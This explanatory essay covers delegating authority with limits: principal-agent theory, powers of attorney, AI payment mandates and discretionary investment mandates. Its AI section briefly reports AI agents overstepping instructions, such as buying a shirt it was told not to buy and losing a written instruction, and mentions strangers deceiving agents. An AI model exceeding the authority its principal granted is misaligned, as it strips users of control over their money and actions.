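Limits can also encourage effort on the job itself. *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024) studies a principal and agent who agree on the right action once they know the facts, but the agent's unseen effort affects those facts. In one example, a manager opens a new branch and decides how many people to employ. The manager can attract more customers by working harder. The head office should set a minimum number of employees, because a lazy manager would then be stuck with a large, empty branch. Where effort makes results more extreme, as when an official tries to invent something new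 instead of adapting an old project, the paper finds that it is best to leave a gap in the permitted range. The official may fund the project generously or drop it, but may not fund it moderately.

### Delegating or asking for advice

Maya could also keep the decision and ask the agent what each repair needs. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of advice in 1982. If Maya believed every figure, the agent would add £100 to it, and if she took £100 off to compensate, the agent would add more. The agent can therefore credibly report only a rough range, not an exact figure. With *b* = 0.1 and a single message, it can tell her only whether the job needs more or less than £300. She then authorises £150 for a small job and £650 for a large one. An agent with a £300 job would like to spend £400, which is halfway between those amounts, so it has nothing to gain by lying.

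Her expected loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.0087 under the best ceiling and 0.010 under full discretion. More conversation or a neutral go-between would barely help. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no form of non-binding advice can bring the loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.030 here. Full discretion gives a loss of *b*², so even full discretion beats the best possible advice when the bias is below 0.25. The best ceiling is at least as good as advice at any bias.

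Wouter Dessein reached the general version of this conclusion in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). He found that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent instead of asking for advice, provided that their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a right of veto typically leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, so an approval step is not always a harmless precaution.

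People seem more reluctant to delegate than this theory suggests. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had 466 participants play managers and workers in an Amsterdam laboratory. Managers had to choose one of three projects, but only the workers knew which of four possible circumstances applied. Both sides wanted the same project in three of the circumstances, and their interests clashed in the fourth. When managers were required to delegate, they adjusted the range much as the theory recommends, permitting an average of 2.6 projects when the chance of a clash was 25%, 1.9 when it was 40% and 1.7 when it was 60%.

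But when managers could choose, they delegated in only 29% to 37% of rounds and otherwise relied on advice. This wasn't obviously a mistake, since advice earned them significantly more than delegation at the middle level of conflict, and there was no significant difference at the other two. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests matched, but they admitted a clash in only 2% to 12% of the rounds that had one. The game also differs from Dessein's main case, in which the agent always leans the same way. In the game, the worker often wants exactly what the manager wants, which makes the worker's advice easier to believe.

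Managers delegated more often when they could set limits. When Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof removed that option, so that managers had to permit all three projects or none, delegation fell from 35% to 15% of rounds at the middle level of conflict and from 29% to 6% at the highest.

### Formal and real authority

Someone who keeps the right to approve a decision may not control it in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Whoever has the information tends to have real authority. Maya may insist on approving every repair, but if she has never seen the damp wall and the agent sends her one quote with a good explanation, she will probably approve it. If she looks into only one job in five, the agent in effect decides the rest.

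Aghion and Tirole also pointed out that checking an agent too closely can give it less reason to investigate, because it expects the principal to overrule it. A principal who is too busy to check much may therefore end up with a better-informed agent, although she gives up some control.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to companies that use commercial AI systems to support decisions. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though a manager still signs everything. AI also adds a third party, the vendor, whose training limits what the system will recommend. Customers can't undo that training by rewriting the prompt. Park tested this with 20 business decisions, each between two options, in which changed circumstances gave the system a legitimate reason to change its recommendation. Meta's Llama model changed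 its recommendation much less readily after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards the vendor's chosen values. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid, though that evidence is indirect because Park couldn't compare them with versions from before alignment training.

If Maya uses an AI agent, the range of actions she permits may be wider than the range it actually considers. She can authorise it to threaten a late-paying tenant with court, but it may never suggest doing so, and she may not notice the omission.

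### When limits reduce effort

Limits can also lower the quality of an agent's work within them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which principals could impose a minimum level of performance before agents decided how much to do. Most agents did less for a principal who imposed the minimum than for one who didn't, and most of those who did less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Similarly, a letting agent who would have inspected a flat monthly out of goodwill might inspect it only twice a year if told to do so at least that often.

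A strict minimum can still benefit the principal if it forces enough extra work to outweigh the lost goodwill. In *Finding the Cost of Control*, Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found that control harmed the principal only when the agents already had a norm of working hard, the principal imposed the control unilaterally and it bore unevenly on the agent, the control was too weak to secure much effort, and the agents didn't use control themselves when they played the principal.

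Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found little sign of the effect in their game. In one situation, a restriction to two projects ruled out the one that both the worker and the manager wanted. A resentful worker could then give up a small payoff to leave the manager with nothing, but workers did this in only 3% to 10% of such cases.

The effect may not carry over to software. It depends on the agent resenting the distrust and withholding effort, and an AI system doesn't give up free time to do extra work. Language models learn from human writing and might imitate some of the reaction, but these experiments tested only people. A written limit could still change an AI agent's behaviour if Qu and colleagues are right that it discourages the agent from using its own judgment. For Maya, the risk of reduced effort is a reason to explain a ceiling to a letting office and perhaps to discuss it first, but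 only a weak reason to leave the ceiling out of an AI agent's instructions.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Maya needs to know *b* to use the formula, and some mistakes about it do more harm than others. Suppose she thinks the bias is £100 and sets the ceiling at £900, but the bias is really £400. Her expected loss is 0.102, which is worse than if she had fixed every repair at £500. If she instead thinks the bias is £400 and sets the ceiling at £600, but it is really £100, her expected loss is 0.027. Compared with the right ceiling, the first mistake adds 0.027 to her loss and the second adds 0.018. When in doubt, she should lean towards the lower ceiling.

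The same algebra applies when the bias varies from job to job. The best single ceiling is 1 minus the square root of the average of *b*², which gives extra weight to large biases even if they are rare. A varying bias may describe AI agents better than a constant one. Suppose that, without a ceiling, an agent would usually spend the right amount, but on one job in ten it would spend £500 too much, whatever the job needs. The best ceiling is about £842, not the £950 that its average bias of £50 would suggest.

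A principal who doesn't know the agent's bias could also offer a choice of ranges and learn the bias from the agent's pick. In Tanner's version, the agent knows its own bias and picks a range before it sees the job. One range covers only moderate amounts, while the other allows higher ones but has a gap in the middle. The more biased agent picks the moderate range because it has little use for low amounts and dislikes the gap. The less biased agent accepts the gap because it values having both ends available. But the gap makes results more erratic, so this works only for a principal who isn't too averse to large errors. Tanner shows that a sufficiently cautious principal should set the same ceiling for all agents.

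Maya also has to be able to enforce the ceiling. In the calculation, the agent can't spend more than *k*. A limit on the payment card comes close to that, and it also caps what a stranger could get by deceiving the agent. A written instruction is weaker because an AI agent can lose it, as Summer Yue's apparently did. A card limit may still fail if the agent can split a £1,200 job into two payments of £600, so Maya may need a monthly limit as well.

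Finally, she has to know what the agent could do. Mark Armstrong and John Vickers relaxed this requirement in 2010 with a model in which the agent alone knows which projects are available. The principal can still describe in advance the kinds of project she will accept, and if the agent has none of those kinds, nothing changes. A spending ceiling wouldn't stop Maya's agent from accepting the neighbour's offer of £4,000 for signing away any further claim, because the offer isn't an expense. To prevent that, Maya needs a limit on the kind of act, whatever the amount.

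## Writing the authority with a power of attorney

Maya can use a power of attorney to limit the kinds of act her agent may perform. This is a document in which a principal authorises someone else to act in legal or financial matters, and it can be very broad. In England, a one-sentence form in the Powers of Attorney Act 1971 lets an agent do anything the principal could lawfully do through an agent. A careful principal wants to grant most of these powers but withhold the few that could ruin her.

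### General words and reserved powers

NCCUSL, a national conference of lawyers, drafted the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) as a model law for American states. The Act separates general authority from reserved powers, which the agent has only if the principal expressly grants them.

The act describes thirteen subjects over which a principal can give an agent general authority, including real property, bank accounts, insurance and taxes. If she writes "real property", the act's whole section on that subject applies as if she had copied it out. If she writes that the agent may do everything she could do, all thirteen subjects are included. She can therefore write two words instead of a page about leases, repairs and planning permits, and she can still strike out anything she doesn't want.

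They may also grant more than she expects. The section on real property covers selling and mortgaging as well as letting and repairing, and another section lets the agent settle claims about any subject in the grant. If Maya's flat were in a state with this law and she wrote only "real property", her agent could sell it, and could probably also accept the neighbour's £4,000.

Section 201(a) lists the reserved powers. The last one is optional for each state.

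| Power that needs an express grant | What the principal could lose |
|---|---|
| Create, change or end a living trust | Control of the trust's assets and of who inherits them |
| Make a gift | The property, with nothing in return |
| Create or change rights of survivorship | The chance to leave a jointly owned asset by will |
| Create or change a beneficiary designation | The choice of who receives a pension or insurance payment |
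| Delegate the authority | The choice of who acts for her |
| Waive her rights under a joint and survivor annuity | Income after her spouse dies |
| Exercise powers she holds as a fiduciary, such as a trustee | Control over duties she owes to other people |
| Disclaim property | An inheritance she would otherwise receive |

According to the official comments, these acts are on the list because they put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. Many of them bring her nothing in return. If the agent sells the flat, Maya has the money and can compare the price with what similar flats fetch, but a gift leaves her with no money and no price to check. Some of the acts are also hard to notice, such as naming a new beneficiary on a life insurance policy. That takes nothing from the principal while she is alive, and the policy pays out after her death, when she can't object.

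Delegation is also risky because the agent could pass the job to someone the principal didn't choose and has never met. The act does let an agent hire advisers without an express grant of authority, including an investment manager who makes the decisions. An agent who chooses and supervises them carefully isn't liable for their mistakes.

It makes sense to reserve these powers by default because people forget to mention them. Suppose 1,000 people sign a general power that doesn't mention gifts, and 200 of them would have wanted the agent to make some. If the default is no gifts, those 200 might each lose £500 in extra tax and missed presents, or £100,000 in all. If the default allows gifts, the other 800 have granted a power they didn't want, and if only 1% of their agents abuse it, taking £100,000 each, the loss is £800,000. These figures are invented, but reserving the powers is the right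 default whenever the rare losses are large enough to outweigh the common small ones.

The principal keeps some protection even after expressly granting authority. If the document mentions gifts without giving details, the agent can give each recipient only a limited amount. An agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant also can't give the principal's property to themselves or to anyone they must support, unless the document allows it.

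French law reserves more decisions to the principal. Under article 1988 of the Civil Code, a mandate in general terms covers only acts of administration, and the principal must expressly authorise a sale, a mortgage or any other act of ownership. The American list mainly protects the principal from losing value, whereas the French rule also protects her choice to keep a particular thing. An agent with a general French mandate could rent out and repair Maya's flat but couldn't sell it, even at an excellent price. The settlement with the neighbour would probably need express authority too, since it gives up a right. The French default is a better fit for someone who is away for six months and wants her flat back.

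### Why outsiders need a list they can check

A power of attorney is useless if nobody accepts it. NCCUSL cites a survey in which 63% of responding lawyers reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept one, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. Under one version of the act, a bank that receives a properly acknowledged power has seven business days to accept it or ask for a certificate, a translation or a legal opinion. A bank that refuses without a permitted reason may have to pay the other side's legal costs.

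In exchange, the bank doesn't have to investigate the agent. It may rely on the document unless it actually knows of a problem, and if the power later turns out to be invalid, the principal usually bears the risk. This makes the reserved list more important, because a bank clerk who can't tell whether a change of beneficiary is wise can still look for a sentence that permits it.

Official statistics on financial abuse rarely isolate powers of attorney. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network counted 155,415 reports of suspected financial exploitation of older people in the year to June 2023, involving about $27 billion. Most concerned scams by strangers. When the victim knew the person who took the money, it was most often an adult child, and adult children are also a common choice of agent. The reports cover only what financial firms noticed and suspected, so they can't be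 used to estimate the share of agents who steal. They do show that principals need protection from both agents and outsiders.

### Strict construction

Long before the uniform act, courts withheld dangerous powers from agents through strict construction, which means reading a power of attorney as granting only what its words plainly cover.

In *Muller v. Bank of America* (2000), the Kansas Court of Appeals applied the rule to a very broad document. Cordelia Muller had signed a general power of attorney in 1986 that let her son Samuel exercise any power she had or might later acquire. In 1993 she put assets into a trust, with a bank as co-trustee, and kept the right to withdraw them. Samuel later demanded everything in the trust. He complained that the fees were excessive, the investments had done badly and the trustee had changed identity at least three times. The bank refused, and he sued.

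The judges agreed that the 1986 document was intended to let Samuel act on all his mother's assets and business, and said that strict construction must not defeat the principal's intent. But withdrawing everything would in effect end the trust, and they held that only the person who made the trust can do that unless she expressly grants someone else the power. Cordelia could have named Samuel in the trust or signed a new power of attorney, but did neither.

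The result protected her from a son who might have emptied the trust. If his complaints were justified, it also left her paying for a poor trustee. Neither side claimed that she had lost the capacity to decide, and the judges found it curious that nobody had brought her into the case to say what she wanted.

Other courts had read agents' authority more broadly. In a 1998 case that the Kansas judges discussed, a Pennsylvania court let an agent end a trust under a document that mentioned only creating trusts and adding to them. That same year, the Colorado Supreme Court required express authority to revoke trusts but didn't require the document to name the particular trust.

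George Pittman, of North Carolina, wanted to keep his family home away from his daughter and his wife's daughter. In 1988 his lawyer drew up a power of attorney naming his wife as his agent. It used the state's standard form, with a few added words that let her "transfer" the house. At his direction and in his presence, she signed a deed giving the house, worth $75,000, to his two sisters, who paid nothing. Pittman died without a will, and his daughter asked the courts to cancel the deed.

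In *Whitford v. Gaskill* (1995), the North Carolina Court of Appeals sided with her because the document didn't expressly mention gifts. The Supreme Court of North Carolina reversed that decision in *Whitford v. Gaskill* (1997). It agreed that a general power of attorney doesn't authorize gifts of land unless it does so expressly. But it found in two dictionaries that "transfer" covers both selling and giving, and concluded that Pittman had expressly granted the authority. It added that this seemed to be what he had wanted.

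Both North Carolina courts applied the same strict rule to the word "transfer" and reached different conclusions. Strict construction narrows the argument to whether the words are express enough, but a judge still has to decide that. Pittman's intention was unusually easy to establish because he stood next to his wife while she signed. Without that evidence, reading "transfer" to include gifts would be much riskier. His relatives would have avoided years of litigation if the original document had included the word "give".

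*The Authority to Make Gifts* (Smith, 2017) explains that North Carolina's version of the uniform act now makes the default clearer. A power of attorney that doesn't mention gifts doesn't authorise any, even if it lets the agent do "all acts that a principal could do". This default is strict, but the agent can still ask the court to approve a gift that is reasonable in the circumstances.

### What the agent must do with the authority

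An agent can stay within the authority granted and still act wrongly, so Section 114 of the uniform act adds duties that the principal can't remove. The agent must act in good faith, stay within the scope of the grant, and follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them. Otherwise, the agent must act in her best interest.

When a principal's known expectations conflict with her best interest, the expectations come first. Suppose Maya charges her elderly tenant £100 a month below the market rent and wants to continue. If her agent knows this, the agent should keep the rent low, even though raising it would be in her best financial interest. If the agent doesn't know, the best-interest test applies, and the agent may raise the rent. NCCUSL advises principals to write down any wish that might look odd to an outsider, such as a plan to invest in a business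 that belongs to the agent. The document needn't list ordinary expectations, because the agent can learn them in conversation.

Knowing what the principal wants doesn't extend the agent's authority. An agent who is certain that Maya wants to give her sofa to charity still needs an express power to make gifts.

Unless the principal changes them, the agent's other duties include loyalty, reasonable care and keeping records of money received and spent. Under the act, an agent who acts carefully in the principal's best interest isn't liable merely for benefiting too. The traditional standard required agents to act solely for the principal's benefit, but most agents are relatives who may own property with the principal or expect to inherit from her. An agent who breaks the rules must restore the property to the value it would otherwise have had. The principal can excuse some breaches in advance,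 but not dishonest or reckless ones.

### Instructions and preferences in England and Wales

A lasting power of attorney, the English document that can remain in force after the principal loses mental capacity, gives the principal separate boxes for instructions and preferences. The attorney must follow instructions, such as "My attorneys must not sell my house." The attorney should take into account preferences, such as "I would like to keep my house for as long as I can afford to," but may depart from them. According to the official form, most people leave both boxes blank.

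The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires attorneys to act in the principal's best interests, which they judge partly by her past and present wishes. Her known wishes therefore carry slightly less weight than under the American act, so she has reason to use an instruction for anything she won't accept.

Instructions can fail because the law doesn't allow them. English law lets an attorney make reasonable gifts on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, to people connected with the principal, and to charities she has supported or might have supported. An instruction to make larger gifts is ineffective, however clearly she words it, and the attorney has to ask the Court of Protection for approval. An American principal could expressly grant the power to make larger gifts.

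Another common mistake is adding a safeguard that contradicts the appointment. For example, a principal appoints two attorneys "jointly and severally", so that either can act alone, but then adds an instruction that both must sign for anything over £5,000. The Public Guardian, the official who registers these documents, may have to ask the court to remove the instruction while the family waits.

A valid instruction can also be too rigid when circumstances change. If the principal needs £1,200 a week for a care home and her only asset is the house, the ban on selling it stops her attorneys from paying for her care. They would have to go to court to get round an instruction she wrote to protect herself. If she had written the preference instead, they would have known what she valued and could still have sold the house when she needed the money. A preference relies on the attorney's good judgment,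 though, and a dishonest attorney can easily claim to have considered it.

An attorney may need specific authority to use a discretionary investment manager, who buys and sells without asking the client about each trade. Hiring one delegates some of the decisions that the principal entrusted to the attorney, and under English law attorneys are generally expected to decide for themselves. The Office of the Public Guardian long advised principals to include an express instruction if they wanted to allow such an arrangement or let an existing one continue. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the law requires this. A principal with investments should include the instruction anyway, since it is easy to add and a cautious firm may refuse to act without it.

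### Written authority for AI agents

The uniform act requires an agent to be a person, meaning an individual, a company or another legal body, so an AI system can't be one. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that AI wallets can't bear legal responsibility under existing US law either. Maya can still write her AI system a document like a power of attorney, but she needs software to do some of what banks and courts do for a human agent's authority.

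In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that the principal approves in advance. An action belongs to the envelope only if it fits the task, rests on permitted evidence, follows a permitted method and falls within the agent's authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and refers the matter to someone else or does nothing outside it.

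Their example is a work trip that needs rebooking because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and flight information less than 15 minutes old. International trips and larger increases need approval. The agent may hold a fare, which it can later release, even when it lacks the authority to buy the ticket.

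An agent often can't be sure that an action passes all four tests, so Armesto and Kolb require more confidence for more severe actions. Suppose Maya's agent is 97% sure that an action passes each test, and the possible errors are independent. It is then 0.97⁴, or about 89%, sure that the action passes all four. That might be enough for a £50 repair with a threshold of 80%, but not for a two-year lease with a threshold of 95%.

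The envelope also has to cover sequences of actions, because checking each step separately would miss a job split into several small payments. A company may also let someone draft or approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

Armesto and Kolb, both executives at a company that develops related products, offer a framework but don't test it. The envelope also depends on someone translating the principal's wishes into tests, and putting "sensibly" in a structured file doesn't make it precise. Still, an empty field for the spending limit makes the gap visible, and agents in AM-Bench were less likely to notice missing limits than any other gap.

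### Payment mandates and unwanted purchases

Machine-readable authority has advanced furthest in payments. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes Google's system for purchases by AI agents. When the user won't be there to approve the final purchase, she signs an "open" mandate that sets limits. The agent finds something to buy and signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the limits using ordinary rule-based code, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The protocol also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

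According to the payments company Eco, an open mandate can set a budget, a range of amounts, permitted payees, payment methods, dates and how often the agent may buy. A stranger's computer can check all of these. This is in effect an extreme form of strict construction, in which no judge considers what the user meant by "transfer".

The agent also drafts the mandate from the user's request. If it misunderstands the request and the user approves the draft without reading it closely, the record will show that she agreed to the wrong thing. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives an example in which every signature could be valid. A family asks for a holiday for under $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

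Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit if they define how software should check them. A rule about refunds would be fairly easy to add, but it would be harder to define a check for whether a hotel suits the family.

The record can also be incomplete when the companies use separate systems. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the AI company has the instruction not to buy. An access permission from weeks earlier may still allow the purchase, and the shop isn't told about the new restriction. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require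 such agents to keep records of their actions, but it wouldn't expressly require records that connect all three companies.

Even a complete record wouldn't determine who pays. AP2 treats signed mandates and receipts as evidence for a dispute but doesn't cover how disputes are resolved. PayPal says that accountability should rest with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not with the agent. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks tend to treat whatever a customer's agent buys as authorised by the customer, and that American Express is the only credit card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. At the conference it covered, a New York enforcement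 attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

The law on powers of attorney deals with this more fully. A bank that relies on the document in good faith is usually safe, and the principal can recover her loss from an agent who broke the rules, if the agent has the money. Payment mandates give merchants similar protection, but the user can't sue an AI agent, and Wagman finds no settled rule that makes anyone else liable in its place. She suggests assigning the loss in advance, perhaps to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, avoids much of the problem for now by asking the user to approve every purchase.

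### Maya's grant

Maya can borrow from all of these. Her grant might read:

1. You may let, insure, clean and repair the flat and collect the rent.
2. You may spend up to £500 on any one job, however many payments it takes, and up to £1,500 in any month.
3. You may not sell, mortgage or give away the flat, let it for more than a year, or use it for holiday lets.
4. You may not settle or give up any claim of mine, pass this authority to anyone else, or let the flat to yourself or your family. You may hire tradespeople.
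5. I would prefer a reliable tenant to the highest rent, but this is a preference.
6. If these lines don't cover something, do what you know I would want, or otherwise what is best for me. Ask me first if you couldn't undo it.

The third line follows the French rule because Maya wants the flat itself back. The fourth stops the agent from accepting the neighbour's offer, which the American list would not have covered. It names the forbidden acts in ordinary words, so nobody should have to work out whether "manage" includes them. Maya states her taste in tenants as a preference because an instruction to accept only reliable ones would lead to an argument about what "reliable" means.

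A letting agent can work from these lines as part of an ordinary contract. If Maya wants them to be a formal power of attorney in England, she has to sign them as a deed. For an AI agent, she should also set the £500 and £1,500 limits on the payment card and give the agent no access to anything that could sign a sale or a settlement. The fifth and sixth lines have no such safeguard, so for those she depends on how well the agent understands her.

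## Setting objectives and limits in a discretionary investment mandate

Maya's letting agent can ring her about an expensive repair, but an investment manager may trade many times a day, and prices can move while the client thinks. Many clients therefore sign a discretionary mandate, which lets the manager trade without asking, within agreed limits that are mostly numerical.

Discretion is part of the EU's legal definition of portfolio management. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines the service as managing portfolios under mandates that clients give "on a discretionary client-by-client basis", according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Article 4 Definitions*. AIMA and MFA's *Consultation Paper on draft guidelines on MiFID II product governance* (2020), a response from two trade associations for fund managers, describes a mandate for one client's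 separate account as a bespoke service. The manager alone makes the decisions, on terms agreed with that client.

The firm must also make sure that its decisions suit the client, so it has to ask about her knowledge, finances and aims, and how much she could afford to lose. ESMA (2022) defines the suitability assessment as the whole process of collecting this information and judging whether a given product is right for her. A trade can therefore be within every numerical limit and still be unsuitable. If Maya has told her manager that she needs most of her savings for a house deposit in six months, putting 65% of them into shares is probably wrong for her, even if her mandate allows it.

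The law also removes one source of bias by forbidding portfolio managers to accept and keep commissions from third parties, as the European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026) notes. But a manager whose fee is a percentage of the portfolio's value still has a reason to discourage withdrawals.

### What each part leaves to the manager

Suppose Maya hands over £100,000 of savings on the terms below.

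| Part of the mandate | Maya's term | What the manager still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Beat the benchmark by 1 percentage point a year, measured over three years | How to do it |
| Benchmark | An index of 60% world shares and 40% government bonds | How closely to follow it |
| Asset ranges | Shares 50–65%, bonds 30–50%, cash 0–10% | The mix on any given day |
| Credit floor | No bonds rated below BBB− | Which bonds to buy above the floor |
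| Concentration limit | At most 5% in any one company | Which companies, and how alike they are |
| Tracking error | At most 3% a year | Where to depart from the benchmark |
| Prohibited assets | No derivatives and no borrowing | Whether to buy anything else that the other limits allow |
| Reporting | A report every quarter, and notice of any breach within a day | What to explain beyond the figures |

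Maya uses the objective and the benchmark to tell the manager what she wants and to judge the results, but neither forbids anything. The benchmark also affects what the manager regards as risky. Cash feels safe to Maya, but a manager who held a lot of it would fall behind the benchmark if shares rose.

The asset ranges work like the spending ceiling on repairs, but they also set a minimum. The manager can move £15,000 into or out of shares without calling Maya, but can't put everything into shares during a boom or sell them all in a panic.

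The credit floor relies partly on the judgment of the agencies that rate how likely borrowers are to repay. BBB− is the lowest rating that counts as "investment grade". Lower-rated bonds usually pay more interest, so a manager trying to beat a benchmark has a reason to buy bonds with the lowest permitted rating. If Maya wants only a few of those, she needs a second limit on how much of them the manager may hold.

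Under the concentration limit, a manager with 60% of the money in shares must invest in at least twelve companies. All twelve could be banks, so Maya may also want a limit for each industry. The ban on derivatives prevents the manager from getting around the asset ranges. Without it, the manager could keep 60% of the money in shares and use futures contracts to gain or lose as much as if 90% were in shares.

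Tracking error is the standard deviation of the gap between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's, so it measures how much that gap varies. If the gap follows a bell curve and the annual tracking error is 3%, the gap will be within 3 percentage points of its average in about two years out of three. A manager who fell behind by exactly half a point every month would have a tracking error of zero, so a limit on tracking error controls erratic results but not consistently poor ones.

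### A breach nobody chose

Maya's manager starts with £60,000 in shares and £40,000 in bonds. Shares then rise by 30% while bonds stay flat, so Maya gains £18,000 without the manager making a trade. The shares are now worth £78,000 in a portfolio of £118,000, or 66.1%, which is above the 65% ceiling.

The manager could also have reached 66.1% by buying too many shares. Investment firms call that an active breach, and a breach caused by market movements a passive breach. Mandates usually treat the two differently because the manager can prevent only active breaches, by checking each order against the limits before placing it. The usual remedy for an active breach is to reverse the trade at once and compensate the client for any loss.

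If a mandate treated both breaches alike, a manager with exactly 65% in shares would be at fault as soon as shares outperformed bonds. A careful manager would therefore stay well below the ceiling and use a narrower range than Maya had allowed. To stay within the limit after a 30% rise in shares, the manager would have to start with no more than 58.8% in them, or 55.3% for a 50% rise.

A cure period solves this by giving the manager time to correct a passive breach. Suppose Maya's mandate gives the manager 30 days to get back within the range. The manager tells her about the breach and stops buying shares. Moving £1,300 from shares to bonds would bring shares down to 65%, but another small rise would cause a new breach. Moving £7,200 would restore the original 60%. If shares fall by 4.8% in the meantime, the breach ends without any sale. If shares are still above the ceiling after 30 days,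 the breach becomes the manager's fault, unless Maya has agreed to an extension.

The right deadline for correcting a breach depends on how easily the manager can sell. Shares in large companies sell in seconds. A bond that has just lost its BBB− rating is harder to sell at a good price, because other managers with the same minimum rating may be selling it too, so Maya might allow several months. But a longer period also lets the manager gamble her money on a recovery. The EU directive on retail investment funds, known as UCITS, doesn't set a number of days. If a fund exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control, it must make correcting this its priority when it sells assets, with due regard for the investors' interests.

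Some clients are less strict about limits. PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001) quotes Clare Murphy, then head of San Francisco's $10.9 billion public pension fund, who accepted that managers could go outside their guidelines if market conditions justified it, as long as they alerted the trustees. This lets the manager decide when to go outside the guidelines, and it only works if the manager reports promptly.

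### Notice of a 10% fall

EU law also requires the firm to report large losses to the client, though this doesn't restrict how the manager invests. If a client's portfolio falls by 10% from its value at the start of the reporting period, which is usually a quarter, the firm must tell her by the end of that business day. It must tell her again at each further 10%.

Better Regulation's *Art. 62 of the MiFID II Delegated Regulation* reproduces ESMA's guidance that firms should measure every fall from the opening value, so Maya would get notices at £90,000, £80,000 and £70,000. A rebound doesn't reset the trigger: in ESMA's example, a portfolio falls from €100,000 to €90,000, recovers to €92,000 and drops to €89,000, and the client gets only one notice. The firm and client may not agree on a higher threshold, such as 15%, according to Better Regulation's *Flexibility allowed by client agreement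 (2)* (2017). ESMA's *Post-sale reporting* (2017) applied the duty to professional clients as well as private ones, but since a 2021 amendment professional clients get these reports only if they ask.

The notice can prompt a client who doesn't follow the markets to ask what has happened and whether the mandate still suits her. It doesn't oblige the manager to sell anything, and it arrives after the loss. It also doesn't show whether the manager or the market caused the loss. If the benchmark fell by 14% and Maya's portfolio by 10%, she would get a notice even though her manager had done well. If her portfolio fell by 9% two quarters in a row, she would lose 17.2% and might never get one.

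A notice may also frighten clients into selling at the bottom of the market. The FCA's *10% depreciation notifications* explains that the UK regulator relaxed its version of the rule in March 2020 to help firms support consumers during the turmoil of the pandemic. The FCA said firms serving private clients could send only one notice per period if they had warned clients not to expect more. Financial Planning Today's *FCA confirms permanent axe for 10% portfolio drop rule* reports that the rule has now been permanently scrapped.

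The EU may also remove the notices. *Retail investment strategy advocacy*, from the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL, says that a pending reform would do so to prevent panic selling. The European Commission expects the reform to apply from July 2029.

### Unilever and the 3% tolerance

In the late 1990s, Mercury Asset Management ran about £1 billion for Unilever's pension fund. According to CMS's *Financial services suing fund managers*, Mercury was to aim to beat a composite benchmark by 1% a year over rolling three-year periods, with a "downside risk tolerance" of 3% below the benchmark over any four consecutive quarters.

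Most of the trouble came from £600 million of UK shares, which a Mercury manager, Alistair Lennard, ran on what The Irish Times' *Unilever, Merrill Lynch settle High Court case* calls "bold investment judgments". The portfolio returned 9.9% in 1997, against 17.8% for the benchmark, and 9.8% in the next quarter, against 11.2%. Over the fifteen months, £100 in the portfolio grew to about £121, compared with £131 at the benchmark's returns. A 10% loss trigger would not have gone off at any point, since the portfolio was making money.

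Unilever dismissed Mercury and sued Merrill Lynch, which had bought Mercury, for £130 million. According to The Irish Times' *Merrill settles Unilever suit*, Unilever alleged that lax controls had let a manager take excessive risks, and also complained of too little diversification. The dispute was mainly about how Mercury had used its freedom to choose shares.

It isn't clear whether Mercury kept to the written limits, because nobody could say for certain whether the 3% tolerance was one of them. The shortfall in 1997 was 7.9 points, far beyond the tolerance. According to PLANSPONSOR, Merrill's lawyers pointed out that the tolerance did not appear in the records of the trustees' meetings, a former trustee admitted that the contract was unclear, and the judge suggested the targets were "nebulous". A risk specialist thought the 3% was a tracking error.

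The two readings lead to very different judgments. Suppose a competent manager beats the benchmark by 1 point in an average year, with a tracking error of 3%. If results follow a bell curve, that manager would still fall more than 3 points behind in about one year in eleven, so treating the figure as a hard limit would penalize the manager for some ordinary bad luck. A shortfall of 7.9 points would happen only about once in 670 years. Extreme years are more common in real markets than on a bell curve, but a result like Mercury's needed explaining on either reading.

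Missing an investment objective does not by itself prove negligence. CMS explains that an objective is a target, not a guarantee, so missing it isn't a breach of contract either. A client who alleges negligence has to show that a competent manager with the same objectives would not have done so badly, and that careless management caused the result. CMS borrows this test from cases about property surveyors, whose valuations can differ and still fall within a reasonable "bracket". A manager who makes a careless mistake may not be liable if the result is still within the bracket, and a manager who took proper care is not liable even if the result falls outside it.

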